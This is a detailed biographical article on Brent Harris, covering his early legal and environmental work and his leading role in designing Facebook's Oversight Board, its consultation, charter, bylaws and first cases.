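# Brent Harris: his career and his governance work at Meta

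## Education and work before Facebook, to 2017

Brent C. Harris is an American lawyer who led the Facebook team that designed the Oversight Board and later became the company's vice president of governance. Concordia's *Brent Harris* (2022), a speaker's biography from an organisation that runs policy conferences, gives him that title as of August 2022. His career is of interest mainly for his work on the Board, because few companies have given outsiders the power to overrule them.

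Facebook changed its corporate name to Meta in October 2021, and the company owns the Facebook and Instagram platforms. Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform removes, limits or leaves up. The Oversight Board is an outside body that Meta funds through a trust, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. "Governance" in Harris's job title has the unusual meaning of designing ways for people outside Meta to check or inform its decisions, and is unrelated to the company's board of directors.

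Harris did environmental work before joining Facebook. University and government documents confirm his degrees and his part in a federal investigation of an oil spill. His job titles in climate philanthropy and consulting come only from the Concordia biography. Speakers or their employers usually supply such biographies, so its larger claims need a second source.

### Stanford and the Hewlett Foundation

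Harris earned a bachelor's and a master's degree at Stanford University in 2004 and a law degree there in 2009, according to *Organizations and Transactions Clinic*, a May 2009 Stanford Law School article that does not give the subjects of the earlier degrees. In between, he spent about two years at the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large grantmaker in California. Concordia's biography of him describes the post as a fellowship and the start of his career, without specifying his work there. At law school he was an editor of the student-run *Stanford Law Review*. Such journals have many student editors at once, and the biography does not give his rank.

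The clinic is the best-documented part of his student years. Jay Mitchell, formerly chief corporate counsel at the clothing company Levi Strauss, left the corporate world in August 2007 to lead it. His students acted as business lawyers for nonprofits, drafting leases, licences and merger papers. Harris and a fellow student, Melissa Magner, worked for Collective Roots, a nonprofit in East Palo Alto, a city near Stanford that had no supermarket. They helped the group set up the city's first farmers' market. The work appears to date from about the first half of 2008, since Magner graduated that year and some 7,000 customers visited the market that summer.

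According to Stanford Law School, the students drew up a plan for the market and rules for running it. They made recommendations on how many farmers it could take, what else could happen on the site and how to settle disputes. Harris told the magazine that "this wasn't just a legal challenge", because they also had to work out how the business would function and help people understand it. Magner said they wanted the document to be straightforward and accessible. This small student project is the earliest recorded case of Harris writing operating rules for a new institution, which he later did at Facebook on a much larger scale.

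### The Deepwater Horizon commission

On April 20, 2010, a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The blowout killed eleven men and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. On May 21, President Obama set up a national commission by executive order to report on the root causes. Its report was due six months after its first meeting, which took place on July 12. The commission appointed Fred Bartlit as chief counsel to investigate the blowout, and Harris joined Bartlit's team.

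The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) lists "Brent C. Harris" as counsel in its acknowledgments and in its lists of the blowout investigation team and commission staff. He was one of four people with that title on a team of ten, below Bartlit and two deputy chief counsels. The report does not attribute chapters or interviews to individual lawyers, so it is not possible to tell from the text which findings Harris worked on. It also does not give his dates of service. The commission published its main report on January 11, 2011, and Bartlit's team released its longer account on February 17, according to ENR's *Deepwater Report Shows Human Error, Not Mechanical Failure, Root of Disaster*. Harris's work there therefore falls between mid-2010 and early 2011. It is not clear what he did in the year after law school.

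Bartlit's team looked for the technical, managerial and regulatory causes of the blowout, and left the clean-up to others. Congress had not given the commission subpoena power, so the investigators relied on companies and witnesses to cooperate. Most did, but Halliburton, the cement contractor, declined to hand over its management documents.

The technical cause was that the cement at the bottom of the well failed to keep oil and gas out. A few hours before the explosion, the crew ran a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well to check whether anything leaks in. The test showed a leak, but BP's supervisors on the rig misread the result, partly because they accepted a physically implausible explanation from experienced members of the rig crew.

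The National Commission's report is distinctive mostly for its findings on management, to which the team traced every technical failure. BP required outside peer review while engineers were planning a well but not after drilling began, and almost every decision the team linked to the blowout came after that point. The well's risk register, which tracked what might go wrong, covered time and cost but not safety. Shortly before the accident, BP had also split its engineers and operations staff into separate reporting lines. Three days before the explosion, the well operations manager wrote to his boss, "What is my authority?" Transocean, which owned the rig, had nearly suffered a similar blowout in the North Sea in December 2009 and had written up the lessons, but the investigators found no sign that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon had read them.

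The team listed nine decisions that raised the risk at Macondo. Each had a safer alternative, and seven of the decisions saved time. BP was paying about $533,000 a day for the rig, had spent more than $142 million on a well it had budgeted at $96 million, and was at least 38 days behind schedule. Almost all staff denied that this had hurried them. The investigators called it "a reasonable inference" that the overruns had affected decisions, consciously or not.

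The findings on regulation were as much about the regulator's capacity as its rules. The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency then responsible for offshore drilling, had one drilling engineer in its New Orleans district office to review several hundred permits a year. Its regulations did not require a negative pressure test. When BP asked to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, three times the permitted depth, the agency approved the request in under 90 minutes. The official responsible admitted that he had no training in the equipment BP cited as the reason for its request.

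Bartlit's team wanted individuals in the companies to take personal responsibility for safety. They thought that more inspectors on the rig would not have prevented the blowout, and that regulators would always be behind if they added a new prohibition after each accident. They also wanted a standing body to investigate future accidents, with its own experts and the power to compel testimony, perhaps modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Wired magazine later suggested, half in jest, that this experience suited Harris to Facebook. He had at least spent part of his early career studying a company whose internal checks had failed and a regulator that could not keep up with it, a problem somewhat like the one he later worked on at Facebook.

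### ClimateWorks, Redstone and the campaign on coolants

After the commission, Harris became vice president for operations at ClimateWorks, a foundation that pools other donors' money for work on climate change. He then became a senior partner at Redstone Strategy Group, a consulting firm for foundations, advocacy groups and companies, where he advised clients' leaders on strategy and policy. Concordia gives this order but no dates for either post. InfluenceWatch, a site hostile to left-leaning organisations but usable for basic facts, lists the Environmental Defense Fund as a Redstone client and dates Redstone's merger with the consultancy Arabella Advisors to January 2023, long after Harris had left.

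According to the biography, Harris was "an architect of partnerships" at Redstone that sought to amend the Montreal Protocol and end the recurring smoke haze in Southeast Asia. If that is right, he was at the firm by 2016, when governments agreed on the amendment.

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners replaced many of those chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but trap hundreds to thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Legal Planet's *Cutting HFCs under the Montreal Protocol* (2016), a post on an environmental law blog, estimated that HFCs caused 1 or 2 percent of the heating from human greenhouse gases at the time, and warned that cutting them would do little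 to reduce the need for deep cuts in carbon dioxide. The case for acting rested on EPA's projection that HFC emissions would rise nearly twentyfold in the coming decades, mostly because people in developing countries would buy more refrigerators and air conditioners.

Harris took up the subject publicly in July 2016, in a New York Times op-ed titled "A Coolant That Threatens to Heat Up the Climate". It appeared less than three months before the decisive negotiations.

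By then governments had been working on an amendment for years. The Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD, 2016) lists proposals from Micronesia and from the North American countries in both 2013 and 2014, and proposals or discussion papers from India, the European Union and a group of African states in 2015. EPA's *Timeline of Actions on HFCs* (2016) records that the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted a further proposal in April 2015, and that all 197 parties to the treaty agreed on a path forward in Dubai that November. They meant to finish in 2016, but still had to settle how fast the cuts would come and when developing countries would have to start.

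Private donors tried to influence that timetable. On September 22, 2016, about two weeks before the final talks, a group of foundations and wealthy individuals pledged $53 million to help developing countries make their cooling equipment more energy-efficient as they gave up HFCs. ClimateWorks' *Philanthropic Community Answers Call from Developing Nations to Create Fund* (2016) explained that a phase-down could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century, and that better efficiency could double the benefit. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that contributed $3 million, said it wanted to give developing countries an incentive to accept a more ambitious schedule, and then to help them meet it. Secretary of State John Kerry announced the money, according to the Heising-Simons Foundation, another donor. The same day, more than 100 countries called for an early date at which HFC use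 would stop growing, as reported in the White House's *Leaders from 100+ Countries Call for Ambitious Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2016).

197 countries adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on October 15, 2016. It commits them to cut the production and use of HFCs by more than 80 percent over about three decades. Richer countries had to begin cutting in 2019. Most developing countries had until 2024 to freeze their use, and a smaller group, including India, had until 2028.

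Concordia's biography describes Harris as an architect of partnerships in support of the amendment, not of the amendment itself. The donors' fund is the obvious candidate, though the biography does not name it. Two of Harris's former employers, ClimateWorks and the Hewlett Foundation, contributed to the fund, and his op-ed shows that he was engaged with the issue at the time. But neither ClimateWorks nor Open Philanthropy mentions Harris or Redstone in its account of the fund. Donors rarely credit their consultants in public, so their omission is weak evidence against his involvement, but the claim that he was an architect still rests on his own biography. Even if he had a leading role in the fund, it supported a negotiation that governments had started years earlier, and the donors' accounts do not measure whether their money changed the schedule.

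### Haze in Southeast Asia

There is even less evidence for the work on haze, the smoke that spreads across the region when forest land and drained peat burn in Indonesia. In the autumn of 2015, some 43 million Indonesians lived in toxic smog, and the air in Singapore and Malaysia reached unhealthy to hazardous levels, according to *Yet Another Haze Crisis* (2019) from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. Indonesia's president created an agency in 2016 to restore peatland. The agency has since rewetted about 1.5 million hectares, according to The Business Times' *Not a short-lived nuisance*. Neither account connects Harris or Redstone with the response, and Concordia does not identify the partnership, its members or its budget.

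The haze crisis did not end. RSIS describes life-threatening smoke over Indonesia and most of Malaysia and Singapore in September 2019. Nisa Novita and Israr Albar, in an article listed on Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Haze* page, wrote of raging fires in Indonesia again in September 2026. The biography's phrase about "ending the haze crisis" can only describe the partnership's hope. By early 2018, Harris had left consulting and was working at Facebook.

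## Joining Facebook and consulting on an Oversight Board, 2018 to mid-2019

Facebook hired Harris in January 2018. The date comes from Kate Klonick's *The Facebook Oversight Board*, a 2020 article in the Yale Law Journal. Klonick had a list of start dates from Facebook's communications staff, and Harris gave her the same month in an interview. Less precise accounts place the hiring between late 2017 and early 2018.

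Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, is the main outside witness to this part of his career. She recorded her interviews, signed no nondisclosure agreement and took no money from Facebook. The company told her nobody else had asked for such access. She suspected it also hoped her work would lend the project credibility, and said so in the article. She retold the story for general readers in *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court* (2021), a New Yorker piece for which she followed the project for eighteen months.

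Harris's earliest dated title is Director of Governance and Global Affairs, which he used in April 2019 when he signed *Getting Input on an Oversight Board* (2019), a post on Facebook's website. Klonick calls him the director of his team and, in her notes, Head of Strategic Initiatives. These are probably different names for one job.

In March 2018, about two months after Harris started at Facebook, journalists reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, testified before Congress in April and before the European Parliament six weeks later. Wired reports that Harris turned to the Oversight Board after the scandal broke. People inside and outside Facebook were already working on the idea in January, so it cannot have come from the scandal. The scandal probably made the company's leaders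 more willing to listen, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other pressures on Facebook at the time, which included Russian interference in the 2016 election and a UN investigation of hate speech against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar.

### Whose idea the Board was

Harris led the design of the Board, but Noah Feldman, a Harvard constitutional law professor, proposed it. According to Klonick, Feldman had the idea on a bicycle ride while staying in California with Sheryl Sandberg, a college friend who was then Facebook's chief operating officer. In a memo, he argued that social media companies should set up court-like bodies to settle hard questions about speech. He imagined that these bodies would cite judges from different countries, and that real courts would one day cite these bodies too. Sandberg passed the memo to Zuckerberg.

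The memo is dated January 30, 2018, so Facebook had presumably recruited Harris before anyone there read it. Harvard Law School's *Harvard Law professor plays instrumental role in creation of Facebook's content oversight* credits Feldman with proposing the Board first. Klonick writes that the company was also working on the concept, though her source is Harris. The Santa Clara Principles, a statement by academics and civil liberties groups, also urged platforms to consider independent external review, and the free-speech organisation Article 19 proposed a council for the whole industry. Feldman's particular contribution was to model the Board on a court, and he had a friend who could take the idea to Zuckerberg.

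Zuckerberg had been thinking for some years about a legislature instead, with users electing representatives. Facebook had let users vote on its terms of service in 2009, but only 0.32 percent of them did, and the company dropped the scheme in 2012. In April 2018, about a week before he testified to Congress, Zuckerberg told Vox that he could imagine an independent body, "almost like a Supreme Court", making the final call on acceptable speech.

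That November he invited Feldman to present the plan to Facebook's board of directors. Some directors doubted that it would do enough for the company's legitimacy, and others feared rulings against its business interests. Zuckerberg defended it, saying that he spent much of his time deciding whether to take down individual high-profile posts and that experts might do this better. Facebook's corporate structure lets him overrule the directors, and he soon ordered the project to begin. On November 15 he promised publicly that the body would exist by the end of 2019. Work was already under way by then, as Harris had been at Facebook for ten months and the company had begun to hire his team.

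### The governance team

The group's full name was the Governance and Strategic Initiatives Team. Klonick describes a core of a dozen employees, mostly in their thirties, who had come from places such as the United Nations, the Obama White House and the Justice Department. One had been a naval intelligence officer and another had worked at the National Counterterrorism Center. Dozens of other Facebook employees worked for the team part of the time. Its members had more experience with public institutions than with software, and some called themselves "true believers" in the Board.

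Harris divided the work among four groups. One looked for Board members, and another worked out the Board's powers and structure. A third planned the Board's staff, software and how it would run itself, and the fourth prepared the launch and the training of members. A separate outreach group, under Zoe Darmé, ran the consultation.

Harris reported to Nick Clegg, a former UK deputy prime minister who joined Facebook in autumn 2018 as head of global affairs and communications. Clegg reported to Zuckerberg. Because Facebook has many layers of management, Klonick took this short reporting line as a sign that the company was serious. Harris later told Politico that the project had stalled inside Facebook until Clegg took it on. If so, Harris made less progress in his first months than one might assume from his early hiring date.

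Some executives doubted the project. Elliot Schrage, who ran policy and communications before Clegg, told people involved that he was sceptical and did not think anyone could improve it. His spokesperson told Klonick that he fully supported better governance but was concerned about how to build a credible program. Clegg was reluctant to give the Board sensitive topics early on, and hoped for a "relatively uncontroversial period". A director of policy joked about how many cases Facebook would have to lose before the Board looked legitimate. Some employees worried instead that the Board might be strong enough to abolish the news feed.

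### The workshops

Facebook began meeting small groups of outsiders in October 2018, before Zuckerberg's announcement. In January 2019 Clegg published a draft charter built around eleven questions, such as who should choose the members and how the Board should pick its cases. The draft suggested a Board of up to 40 members and said Facebook would choose the first ones. The company then held two-day workshops in six cities: Singapore and Delhi in February, Nairobi in March, Mexico City and New York in May, and Berlin in June.

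About forty people came to the first workshop, in Singapore on February 20. The team had prepared no presentation because it expected participants to say what they thought of the Board, but they had come to find out what the Board was. The team added an introduction and group exercises for the second day and used that format at every later workshop.

Participants sat at small tables, each acting as a panel of the future Board. They read a case on an iPad alongside Facebook's Community Standards, the company's public rules on posts, and voted on whether the post should stay up. After a few hours of discussion they voted again, so the team could measure how many people had changed their minds.

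Facebook (2019), in its report on the consultation, describes four sample cases and what the company had decided in each:

- A user posted a list of male academics whom others accused of harassment or abuse, without proof. Facebook left it up because it drew attention to a continuing social issue.
- A page in India used discriminatory language about a demographic group, apparently as satire. Facebook restored the posts.
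- A candidate for office livestreamed himself or herself disparaging a passer-by's gender identity. Facebook put the passer-by's safety above the news value and removed the video.
- A government official warned a minority to be cautious and compared it with groups that had faced genocide. Facebook removed the comments as hate speech.

All four were hard because there were good reasons on each side. Each also concerned a single post, which is the kind of problem a court can handle. Clegg wrote in the report's foreword that the Board would not hear disputes about how the news feed ranked posts, although he called that issue pressing.

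Facebook also used the workshops to look for Board members. An employee usually sat at each table and noted who listened, who showed insight and who could deal with hostile opinions. Harris told Klonick that the process was "maybe Facebook's first true global recruiting process". This was efficient, but it meant that Facebook was also evaluating people who had come to criticise the plan.

### "Kill All Men"

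One case that came up in several cities was a yearbook photograph of a smiling girl with a cartoon thought bubble reading "Kill All Men". Facebook had removed it under its hate-speech rules, which ban attacks on people for their sex or gender identity.

In New York, many of the 43 participants found the removal simplistic. One woman said the post was a joke and the rules needed an exception for humour. Facebook already had one, but it applied only where the user's intent was clear, and nobody could tell from the picture what this user had meant. A wider exception would protect people who presented real hatred as a joke. Carmen Scurato, of the advocacy group Free Press, argued that the rules should consider women's historical disadvantage, which would mean treating an attack on men differently from the same attack on women. The group voted to restore the post, but no one knew how to turn that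 result into a rule.

Sixty percent of the participants in New York voted to restore it, against 40 percent in Nairobi, so a Board deciding by simple majority would have reached opposite decisions in the two cities. Darmé guessed that people who live with less rule of law, and can more easily imagine a group trying to carry out such a threat, care more about safety and less about free speech. Klonick thought the full explanation was probably more complicated. The votes are weak evidence of a difference between the cities, because with around forty people in each room the gap was only about eight votes, and Facebook had chosen whom to invite. But they do show why a single worldwide rule about jokes would be difficult to write, even for people acting in good faith.

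Facebook used the same case at a public town hall and a smaller roundtable in Norman, Oklahoma, Harris's home town, around the start of June. Brownfield (2019), in *I Participated in Facebook's "High Court" Roundtable*, adds that a New York comedian wrote the post as an attempt at satire. Once the panel knows that, the existing exception for humour might well cover the post, and the dispute is mostly about how much Facebook should find out before it removes something.

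Mike Brownfield worked for the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank that Facebook had invited for its point of view. He found the staff earnest but thought the exercise was futile, since forty people could never keep up with the posts of more than two billion users. He asked an employee whether Facebook wanted the Board so that it could hand off unpopular decisions and disclaim responsibility. She said no, but he was not convinced. At the town hall, the audience applauded a retired teacher who asked for rules against false information, including Russian interference, which was the opposite of what Brownfield wanted. He predicted that the Board would censor more, especially on the right, but his only support for this was a general distrust of the company.

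### Numbers and complaints

The online part of the consultation opened on April 1. Harris announced that it would last six weeks, but Facebook kept it open for eight, until May 27. The law firm Baker McKenzie managed the project and reviewed the submissions, then wrote the summary jointly with Facebook's researchers.

Harris gave the consultation's totals in *Global Feedback and Input on the Facebook Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (2019), posted on June 27, and repeated the main ones in July. More than 650 people from 88 countries had attended the six workshops and 22 roundtables, and the company had received over 1,200 public submissions. Staff had also talked individually with more than 250 people.

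Most of the submissions consisted only of answers to an online questionnaire, which was mostly multiple choice. Facebook counted 1,206 respondents, of whom only 138 also wrote essays. Facebook still consulted far more than it usually did before changing its rules, and 27 civil society groups and individuals signed a statement welcoming the consultation. However, the participants were not a representative sample of users, and Klonick notes that Facebook disclosed little about how it found the 250 people or what effect they had.

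The most awkward complaint was about secrecy, because the Board was supposed to make Facebook more open. The company asked workshop participants to sign nondisclosure agreements, and a few people in Singapore, Nairobi and New Delhi refused in protest at its lack of transparency. In Berlin someone took over the microphone and accused Facebook of killing democracy. Facebook's own report quotes a critic who said the process was neither iterative nor transparent enough to give the Board any legitimacy. Facebook partly met this objection by publishing the feedback, with appendices, but only after the meetings were over.

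People agreed most about general aims. Ninety-five percent of respondents thought the Board should be able to recommend changes to Facebook's policies. Most wanted a set of values to guide it but disagreed about which values. Many distrusted a Board whose members Facebook had picked, but using a separate selection committee would still leave Facebook "picking the pickers". Darmé said the most controversial question was how much power the Board should have. Some outsiders wanted it to write all of Facebook's rules, so the team tried this in a simulation, but the participants never produced a policy.

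Klonick and Evelyn Douek, a Harvard researcher who had advised the team, wrote on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, that the report raised more questions than it answered and that it was unclear what users wanted. That is a fair reading, since Harris's team learned from the consultation which choices would draw criticism but still had to make those choices itself in the final charter that September.

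### The Chatham House interview

Harris explained the project at more length on July 16, 2019, in an interview with Thomas Farrar of Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. *Brent Harris on Facebook's Approach to Content Oversight* (Farrar, 2019) gives Harris's title as Director of Global Affairs. Harris mostly said "we", meaning Facebook, and several of his answers restated positions that Zuckerberg had already taken, so the interview is better evidence of what the company wanted him to defend than of his private views.

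Harris argued that a private company "shouldn't hold the full responsibility" for decisions about the speech of over two billion people. He said outsiders should have a say, and that this would make the Board stronger than if Facebook had launched it alone. He also repeated Zuckerberg's call for government regulation of elections, privacy, data portability and harmful content. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Facebook wanted the Board as a substitute for regulation, though a company can ask for laws in general and still resist particular ones.

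Farrar asked how the Board would work in countries whose values conflict with international human rights norms. Harris replied that Facebook could not delegate more power than it held, and that national laws bind Facebook wherever it operates. The Board therefore could not replace local law, and would act only where the law left Facebook a choice. The argument is sound, but it means that where a government legally requires Facebook to remove criticism of the government, the Board cannot order the company to restore it, even though users there may most need an independent judge.

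Harris gave a personal view on whether regulation could improve Facebook's algorithms. One concern he raised was that governments are not necessarily in the best position to design and understand products, and do not always know the technical issues well. He still expected more regulation of technology.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes had called for the company's break-up, and Farrar asked whether its dominance threatened competition. Harris said that the market felt very competitive "for us". He added that moderation and privacy need large systems, investment and technical knowledge, which splitting up the company would not strengthen. That argument is about the quality of moderation rather than competition, though smaller firms may indeed find moderation harder to pay for. Harris was also defending his employer's size while building a Board on the premise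 that Facebook had too much power over speech to use it alone. Supporters of a break-up started from much the same premise but wanted to reduce that power.

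## Writing the Oversight Board's rules and opening it, mid-2019 to 2021

Over the summer of 2019, Harris's team turned the results of the consultation into a charter, the Board's founding document. Some of them called it the constitution, and at one meeting they used pens topped with feathers, in imitation of the American founders' quills. Klonick, who sat in on the work, noticed that someone had cut some of the dry legal language from the early drafts. Harris told her that the feedback was coming "from people high in the company, who are not lawyers". She pointed out that someone had also changed "users" to "people" throughout, as if the Board would govern everyone in the world. Harris exchanged glances with a colleague and said the feedback was coming from "people very high in the company". His team later told her that Zuckerberg had been editing the charter to make it "more approachable".

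Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019) kept Zuckerberg's wording, but it uses "people" as shorthand for people registered to use the company's services, so his edit did not widen the Board's reach. Although Harris led the drafting, Zuckerberg, the chief executive whom the Board would be able to overrule, was also revising the charter himself.

### The charter

Facebook published the charter on September 17, 2019. Harris explained the main choices the same day in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board*, a post on the company's website. People had often told Facebook that the Board must be independent, and the team's main answer was a trust. Facebook funds the trust, which pays the Board's members and staff. Facebook also chooses the trustees, however, who appoint members and can remove them for breaking a code of conduct but not for how they decide cases.

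Harris announced a Board of 40 members serving three-year terms, and the charter allows each member up to three terms. Facebook would choose a few co-chairs, who would then choose the other members together with the company. After that, a committee of the Board would select new members. Harris wrote that the team agreed with critics that Facebook alone should not name the whole Board. His plan reduced but did not remove the problem of Facebook "picking the pickers", because the company still chose the co-chairs.

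The Board can order Facebook to restore or remove a post, and Facebook must comply unless doing so could break the law. The ruling binds the company only on that post. If Facebook finds identical posts in a "parallel context", it applies the ruling to them if it considers this technically and operationally feasible. The Board can also make policy recommendations, which are advice about the rules themselves. Facebook must consider and answer these but can reject them. Harris expected the Board's "lasting influence" to come from these recommendations.

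The Board's past decisions mainly guide its own panels, which should treat them as "highly persuasive" when the facts or policies are similar. Unlike a supreme court's precedent, which changes the law for everyone under it, a Board decision leaves Facebook's moderators applying the same rules until the company changes them.

Both users and Facebook can bring cases to the board. Harris said Facebook would refer cases that were both significant and difficult. A case is significant if the post threatens someone's voice, safety, privacy or dignity, affects many people or illustrates a larger trend, and matters to public debate. A case is difficult if people dispute Facebook's decision, the company's policy gives no certain answer, and a reasonable person could see arguments for either outcome. These tests select hard public controversies and exclude the plain mistakes that probably bother more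 users, such as a moderator misreading a harmless joke.

### The trust and the bylaws

Facebook set up the trust at the end of 2019, along with a company under it to employ the members and staff, and committed $130 million that it could not take back. On January 28, 2020, it published proposed bylaws, the Board's detailed operating rules. Harris presented them on a press call, transcribed in Facebook's *Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (2020). He also introduced Thomas Hughes, formerly head of Article 19, as director of the Board's staff. An interim trustee, Brown Brothers Harriman, had appointed Hughes before the Board had any members, but he would work for them.

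Harris himself raised the question of why Facebook had written these rules instead of leaving them to the members. He said the team wanted to use what it had learned from the consultation and to get the Board working soon. He also thought it would be unfair to make the members spend their first months drafting procedures.

That is reasonable, but Harris added that the Board could amend the bylaws "without input from Facebook", and in September he had written that only the Board would be able to change them. Both statements overstated the Board's control over the bylaws. *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020), a hostile but well-documented dossier from the American advocacy group Accountable Tech, collects what journalists and lawyers found in them. TechCrunch reported that the Board needed Facebook's approval to change critical sections, including the one on case review. According to the legal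 site Just Security, Facebook only had to consult the Board before changing the section on deadlines, appeals and eligible content, as long as it respected the charter and took away no power it had already granted.

### One post from appeal to ruling

In one of the Board's first cases, a user had posted photographs that he said showed razed churches in Baku, Azerbaijan, and were evidence of the persecution of Armenians. He complained of "Azerbaijani aggression" and called Azerbaijanis "taziki", which literally means washbowls but plays on a Russian slur. Facebook removed the post as hate speech.

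A user who wants to appeal to the Board must first exhaust Facebook's own appeals. Harris (2020) explains in *Preparing the Way Forward for Facebook's Oversight Board* that the user then has 15 days to take the case to the Board. The user can also submit a written argument. The Board takes few of these cases. Facebook told Klonick that as many as 200,000 posts become eligible every day, while company representatives quoted in Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019) expected the Board to take dozens of cases rather than thousands.

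The Board accepted this case and assigned it to a panel of five, whose names it does not publish. At least one panel member must come from the region concerned. The panel reads the user's statement and Facebook's explanation of its decision, but hears no oral argument. Some Board members thought it strange to apply a hate-speech rule to a complaint against a dominant group. The panel consulted outside experts, including the UN special rapporteur on minority issues and a Ukrainian think tank, and learned that persecuted groups often use offensive language in their struggle for equality. One member told Klonick that the idea was new and compelling.

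The majority still agreed with Facebook and kept the post down. A minority thought that removal was disproportionate and that Facebook should have considered a milder measure, and the published decision includes their view. Before publication, every panel sends its draft to the whole Board, which can order a fresh review by majority vote. If the Board reverses Facebook, the company has seven days to act.

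The bylaws allowed 90 days for the whole process, counted from Facebook's last decision. Abril (2020), in *Facebook's board for ruling on questionable content takes shape*, warned that users might wait nearly 100 days, but she added Facebook's seven days to the Board's 90, which already included them. Three months is still a long time for a post about current events, as reporters told Harris's colleagues on the call.

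In another early case, the Board overruled Facebook. A user in France had posted a video complaining that the government would not authorise hydroxychloroquine, an anti-malarial drug, with an antibiotic as a treatment for COVID-19. Facebook removed the post, fearing that people would medicate themselves. The panel thought this unlikely because French pharmacies did not sell the combination over the counter, and it issued a binding order to restore the post. It also encouraged Facebook to attach a link to better scientific information, but Facebook was free to decline.

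### A late opening

The Board opened well behind the schedule that Harris and his colleagues gave in September 2019.

| Step | Plan in September 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First members named | By the end of 2019 | May 6, 2020 |
| First cases accepted | Early 2020 | October 2020 |
| Appeals open to users | First half of 2020 | October 2020, at first for a random 5 percent of users |
| First rulings | No date given | January 2021 |

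On the January press call, a reporter from Le Monde asked Harris why Facebook was late in choosing members. He answered that interest in the Board had been tremendous, that the team wanted to take every candidacy seriously, and that its vetting was equivalent to the vetting of judicial nominees. This is believable, since Facebook had received thousands of nominations, but it explains the delay only until May. Between May and October, the members were still in training, and Facebook had not finished the software they would use to read cases.

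A spokeswoman for the Board told NBC News that the delay was "pretty old news" and that the timetable had been the same throughout 2020. That is hard to reconcile with Harris's January post, in which he expected the Board to begin operations "within the next few months".

Facebook named 20 members in May. Clegg wrote in *Welcoming the Oversight Board* that they had lived in over 27 countries and that Facebook could not remove them. In *Facebook Names the 20 People Who Can Overrule Mark Zuckerberg*, Levy (2020) counted five from the United States and four from Europe, but only one from India, the country with the most Facebook users. Some employees were angry about Michael McConnell, a conservative former judge who had argued in the Supreme Court that the Boy Scouts should be allowed to exclude gay people. Harris told Klonick that most of the world is "much more ideologically conservative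 than Menlo Park", where Facebook has its headquarters, and that the company had to decide whether the Board should reflect this. President Trump disliked the membership for the opposite reason to the employees and called Zuckerberg to complain, but Facebook did not change it.

Because of the delay, the Board could not rule on Trump's post that spring about protests against police violence, "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", which Facebook left up. Members discussed the post for two hours and decided to say nothing. In October, CNN asked Harris whether the Board would hear cases about the coming presidential election. He said that Facebook did not want to put "undue pressure" on the members and that they should say when they were ready. His answer was incomplete, because the charter let Facebook send the Board an urgent case for expedited review, which the Board had to accept.

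### Appeals and referrals

The most damaging criticism came from Evelyn Douek, one of the team's advisers, though her paper *Facebook's Oversight Board* (2019) called the project "one of the most ambitious constitutional projects of the modern era". "This is the opposite of what was promised," she told the team at a meeting. The charter had promised appeals both to people whose posts Facebook removed and to people who had reported someone else's post, but under the bylaws only the first group could appeal at the start.

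The limit mattered because many of the worst complaints about Facebook, such as hate speech and disinformation, concern posts that it leaves up. Facebook itself could refer such posts to the Board, along with questions about advertisements, groups and pages, so Accountable Tech was wrong to say that the Board's jurisdiction covered only removals. Users could not make these referrals, and Douek argued that this "stacks the deck" in Facebook's favour. She also noted that Facebook could avoid the risk of an appeal by pushing a difficult post down the news feed, where few people would see it, instead of removing it.

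Harris replied in his January post that, as it improved the technology, Facebook wanted to add appeals against posts it had left up. On the press call he said that the Board needed a chance to "walk" first. His colleague Fay Johnson, a product manager, explained more fully that an appeal against someone else's post involves two users, and that the one who wrote the post needs privacy and a chance to respond. Facebook opened these appeals in April 2021, so the promise was sincere, but they came too late for the 2020 election. Other extensions took much longer. The Board took on its first review of the company's approach to disabling accounts in the second half of 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

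An early test of Douek's point about referrals came in January 2021, when Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely after his supporters stormed the Capitol. Only Facebook could refer the suspension to the Board, so its executives could have withheld the company's hardest case. Members of the governance team and the trust told the company's leaders that doing so would undermine the Board's legitimacy. Klonick reports that Harris compared the Board to Tinkerbell in *Peter Pan*, because however well the team built it, it would become real only if enough people believed in it. Clegg agreed that the Board should have the case, and Facebook referred it the day after President Biden's inauguration. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected to its indefinite length.

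### Binding rulings and optional advice

When Facebook named the first members, Harris told CNBC that the company would implement the Board's decisions "unless they violate the law". The exception matches what he had told Farrar about national laws. On the January call, Thomas Streinz of New York University asked who would decide whether a legal restriction kept a case from the Board. Heather Moore, who led the work on the Board's structure, did not say who would decide, but replied that the team had drawn the exception narrowly, to protect the Board and Facebook's staff from criminal or regulatory penalties.

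Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former Danish prime minister, would not join the Board until Zuckerberg personally promised her that Facebook would follow its decisions. Her caution was sensible. In a later article, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek points out that the Board's rulings "technically bind no one" and that it exists "at the whim of its creator". Harris conceded much the same thing in his remark about Tinkerbell. Meta's main reason to follow a ruling is that breaking a very public promise would be embarrassing.

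Meta made a weaker promise about policy recommendations. Harris's January post committed Facebook to answer each one publicly within 30 days, and the company said it expected to reject some. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 31, 2025, according to Turner, though a response can be a refusal or a promise to look into the matter. The Board complained in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta had left a few recommendations under "feasibility assessment" for more than two years.

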